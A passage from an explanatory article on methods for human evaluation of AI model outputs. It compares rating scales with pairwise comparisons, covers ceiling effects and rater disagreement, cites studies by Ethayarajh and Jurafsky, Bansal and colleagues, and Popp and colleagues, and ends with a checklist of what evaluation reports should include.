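Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's more serious objection is that an average lets good answers make up for a terrible one, whereas a company might refuse to release a chatbot that produces offensive text even once in a thousand answers. They also argue that using the same scale doesn't make different people's ratings suitable for averaging, since someone who uses the whole range influences the result more than someone who uses only two points. They cite Craig Boutilier's 2003 proof that, given one technical condition, ratings can be averaged if everybody agrees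 on the best and worst possible texts and gives them the same two scores. Such agreement is plausible for translation but hard to arrange for stories, which can be excellent in so many ways.

Their alternative is to ask about the models instead of the texts. A rater reads several samples from each of two models and estimates the percentage chance that one is the better writer. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky tried both methods with 90 crowd workers, who each read five stories by a person and five by each of four sizes of GPT-3 (from smallest to largest, Ada, Babbage, Curie and Davinci). The researchers expected raters to prefer each larger model to the next smaller one, to prefer human writers to Ada, and to have no preference between human writers and Davinci.

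| Comparison | Expected | Average estimated chance that the first writes better | First minus second in average rating, 1–5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada and people | People better | 42% | −0.82 |
| Babbage and Ada | Babbage better | 69% | +0.64 |
| Curie and Babbage | Curie better | 63% | +0.32 (not significant) |
| Davinci and Curie | Davinci better | 58% | +0.24 (not significant) |
| People and Davinci | No preference | 54% (not significant) | −0.39 |

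By the researchers' count, the estimates recovered all five expected results and the ratings only two. But the ratings did put all four models in the expected order, with two of the gaps too small to be significant. The fifth comparison counts as a failure because earlier work had found that people can't tell Davinci's stories from human ones, though they might still prefer one kind.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky say that each of their tests was almost certain to detect a difference of the size observed. Such a test would have found the gaps of 0.32 and 0.24 significant, so their power calculation is probably wrong. The experiment is decent evidence that asking about whole models is more sensitive than averaging ratings, but weaker evidence that the ratings misrepresented what people preferred.

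The article also includes evidence for averages. In 2016 WMT tried averaging scores from 0 to 100, which ranked systems much as its earlier comparisons of translations had, and it adopted the scores the next year. An estimated chance that one model is better also doesn't show how much better it is or which of its answers were bad.

### Ratings or comparisons

In a pairwise comparison, a rater sees two answers to the same request and chooses the better one. This suits small differences, because two answers that would both get a 5 don't have to end in a tie. It also removes most of the effect of a rater's strictness. Developers usually turn the choices into a score for each model with a formula such as Bradley and Terry's:

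P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b*))

A model that scores 1 point higher than another should beat it about 73% of the time. Adding 10 to every score wouldn't change these predicted win rates, so the scores can't show whether any of the models is good.

Comparisons also don't record how much worse the losing answer was. Suppose raters compare the steady and erratic assistants from the earlier example, choosing the answer they would have rated higher and declaring a tie when the ratings would be equal. If the quality of one assistant's answer to a request is unrelated to the quality of the other's, the erratic assistant wins 42% of the time, loses 35% and ties the rest. It wins the comparison despite its lower average rating because a very bad answer counts as one loss, the same as an answer that was only slightly worse.

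In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had people rate answers from Alpaca-7B, an early open model, on a scale of 1 to 7. Separately, people compared the same answers in pairs, choosing the better one or calling them equal. The researchers then checked whether the ratings agreed with these choices.

| Result for the same pair of answers | Share of 500 pairs |
|---|---|
| Same winner | 27.3% |
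| Tie in both | 13.3% |
| Tie in one, a winner in the other | 45.0% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

Bansal and colleagues report that the two formats disagree about 60% of the time. In most of these disagreements, one format gave a tie and the other didn't. Ratings produced more ties because they had to be whole numbers. When both formats gave a winner, the winners differed in about a third of cases. Some of this is ordinary disagreement between people. A fourth person who made the same comparisons as three others matched the group's verdict only 62.7% of the time, counting it as half a match when only one side called a tie.

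Judging answers in one format may also favour models trained on that format. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings by GPT-3.5 and another on its comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers. When people judged the results by comparison, the model trained on comparisons gained 11.2 percentage points over the original and the one trained on ratings gained 5.3. When people judged by rating, the gains were 4.3 and 5.0. This 0.7-point reversal is tiny for a test with 553 requests and may be chance, but the comparison-trained model's large advantage did disappear.

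Models are harder to compare when they are closer in quality. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), people compared replies written for carers of people with dementia. Agreement was high (kappa of 0.78) when a new model was compared with a much weaker one, but only 0.43 when it was compared with GPT-5.4.

In *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, Popp, Keck and colleagues tried six methods on the same eight texts, two from each of four models. Two were spoken and written comments, which don't produce a ranking. The other four were ratings from 1 to 5, yes-or-no questions about each quality, comparisons of every pair of texts, and best-worst scaling, in which people pick the best and worst of four texts. The researchers also estimated how many people each method would need to find differences between the texts, and what that would cost at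 €12 an hour.

| Method | Minutes per person | People needed for eight texts | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings from 1 to 5 | 26 | 13 | €69 |
| Yes-or-no questions | 33 | 160 | €1,044 |
| Best-worst scaling | 38 | 153 | €1,170 |
| Pairwise comparison | 61 | 187 | €2,297 |

The time measurements are more reliable than the cost estimates, because only five people used each method and the estimates of how many people would be needed are therefore very rough. Each comparison took about 13 seconds and each rating about 20, but comparing eight texts meant judging 28 pairs on ten qualities each. Three of the five people who made the comparisons found the task tedious, and some started to skim.

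GPT-4 came first with all four methods, while the order of the other models varied. It won because both of its texts were decent. Other models wrote some better texts but also much worse ones. Popp and colleagues had chosen a good and a bad text from each model's 20 outputs, which favours a consistent model more than a random sample would.

The interviews showed that nearly half of the participants had trouble judging whether a text was "honest", one of the ten qualities, because they associated honesty with the author's intentions. A ranking would not have shown this problem.

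Direct comparisons are usually better for choosing between two versions of similar quality. Ratings are better for finding bad answers, following one assistant over time, or comparing many assistants with little work. Developers can collect both by having people rate two answers side by side and then choose between them.

### When most answers get a 5 or a 6

A ceiling effect occurs when scores are so close to the top of the scale that better answers can't score much higher. The table shows how the average score changes as hidden quality rises one point at a time, with the same thresholds as before and a standard deviation of 1.

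| Average hidden quality | Average rating | Answers rated 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.0 | 7% |
| 5 | 4.9 | 31% |
| 6 | 5.6 | 69% |
| 7 | 5.9 | 93% |

The three improvements are equally large, but the average rises by 0.9, then 0.7, then 0.3. A developer who looked only at averages might conclude that progress was slowing, even though the last improvement cuts the share of answers rated below 6 from 31% to 7%.

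Measures of agreement such as weighted kappa also drop when nearly every answer gets top marks. In Goodman and colleagues' study, the two physicians' weighted kappa for accuracy was 0.7 for GPT-3.5's answers but 0.4 for GPT-4's. For completeness, which they rated on a separate three-point scale, it was 0.5 for GPT-3.5 and 0.01 for GPT-4. These drops don't necessarily mean that the physicians rated GPT-4's answers less carefully.

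Before changing the scale, the developer should find out whether the answers deserve their high ratings. *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (2020) reports that users gave the top score of 5 to 44% of the chatbot conversations they rated. An expert reread 50 of those and gave 27 a 4 or less. The problem in that case was how users rated, and better answers would not have fixed it.

If the 6s are deserved, the simplest remedy is a harder set of requests. The developer should keep some ordinary requests too, since an assistant can improve on hard requests and get worse on easy ones. Rating separate qualities can also help. In *PeerPen* (2026), people rated two AI writing aids for volunteers who give mental health support online. Both aids scored about 4.8 out of 5 for readability and safety. They differed clearly only in how actionable the advice was, averaging 3.82 and 4.24.

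Another option is to rate answers against a typical one, which leaves room for scores above and below it. For *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), five admissions officers compared each essay with a typical one and chose one of six points, the lowest meaning "much weaker" and the highest "much stronger". Such a scale can't show whether essays in general are improving unless the typical essay stays the same. Stronger wording for the top points can also spread the ratings out, as it did for freelancers. When two assistants both get mostly 6s even on hard requests, pairwise comparison is probably the best remaining option. It needs plenty of raters because they will often disagree.

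### Better essays from a less helpful assistant

A user's rating of an assistant can go down while the work done with it gets better. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, October 2026) describes a Microsoft Research experiment in which 297 people each wrote two business briefs with GPT-5.3. For the first brief, a random half had extra panels in the writing program for specifying who the reader was, what the brief should achieve and how to break the task into parts, and the assistant used their choices. The other half had an ordinary chat window beside the document. Nobody had the panels for the second brief.

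| First brief, difference made by the panels | |
|---|---|
| Quality according to a model judge, 1–4 | +0.09 |
| Quality according to people who read a sample of the briefs, 1–4 | +0.44 |
| Helpfulness of the AI according to the writers, 1–5 | −0.34 |
| Writers' sense of control, 1–5 | −0.25 |
| Mental workload reported by the writers, 1–10 | +0.75 |

The language model was the same in both groups, so the lower helpfulness ratings were due to the panels. Writers with the panels took about 28 minutes instead of 16 and found the work harder. They felt the extra effort but couldn't see the benefit, because they never saw what they would have written without the panels. On the second brief, the group that had used the panels still did slightly better (+0.07 as scored by the model judge), and the two groups reported about the same workload.

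The size of the improvement is uncertain. On the 107 briefs scored by both the model judge and the human readers, the difference on the first task was only 0.07 in the judge's scores, compared with 0.44 in the readers'. The readers saw the briefs with their headings and lists, which were more common in the group with the panels. The researchers gave the judge plain text because they had found that layout affected its scores. But headings alone don't seem a good explanation for the readers' largest difference, which was 1.2 points for the feasibility of the recommendations. The judge's scores showed almost no difference there.

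A developer who tested the two versions by asking users how helpful the AI was would have dropped the panels. The ratings accurately reflected that the panels made the assistant more tiring to use, but they measured the experience of writing. Someone has to read the briefs to find out how good they are.

*Beyond Imitation* (2026) describes a similar pattern for an AI system that reviews scientific papers. Users who found its feedback more critical tended to rate it as less helpful, though the correlation was weak (−0.29). They may have disliked criticism, or the criticism may have been wrong. Users also considered the review's section on weaknesses the least accurate.

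### What to report

A result such as "our assistant scored 5.2 out of 6" is nearly useless on its own. Popp and colleagues cite a standard form for the details, the Human Evaluation Datasheet, whose third version came out in December 2024. A report doesn't have to use the form, but it should include at least the following:

- The wording of every point on the scale, the question and the instructions. A 5 meant "nearly all correct" to the physicians, and on the constructed scale it means that the answer is ready to use and adds something useful.
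- How the developer chose the requests and the answers, with model versions and dates. If some answers were replaced or scored again, the report should say which ones and why.
- Who the raters were, how they were trained and paid, how many scored each answer, and whether they were users of the assistant or outsiders.
- What the raters had in front of them, including formatting, other answers and any sign of which model wrote what.
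- The number of ratings at each point for each assistant, next to the average. Without the counts, nobody could have noticed the misprint in the physicians' study.
- Whether a number counts answers or ratings. Goodman and colleagues mention 31 original scores below 6 in the melanoma set. With 44 answers and a median of 6, there can't have been 31 answers below 6, so they were presumably counting the two physicians' scores separately.
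- The difference between the assistants with a margin of error. For the 180 medical answers, the usual formula gives 4.4 plus or minus 0.25. That treats the answers as independent, although each physician scored about six, so the real margin is wider if some physicians were stricter than others.
- Agreement between raters, with the name of the measure. For the 44 melanoma answers from GPT-3.5, Goodman and colleagues give a weighted kappa of 0.7. An earlier version of the study, Johnson, Goodman and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Accuracy and Reliability of AI-Generated Medical Responses*, gives 0.3, apparently without weights, and 0.5 after merging the six points into three bands (1–2, 3–4 and 5–6).
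- Any ratings left out and any correction for strict or lenient raters, with the result before and after.
- The individual ratings, if privacy allows, with an anonymous number for each rater, so that other people can try a different summary.
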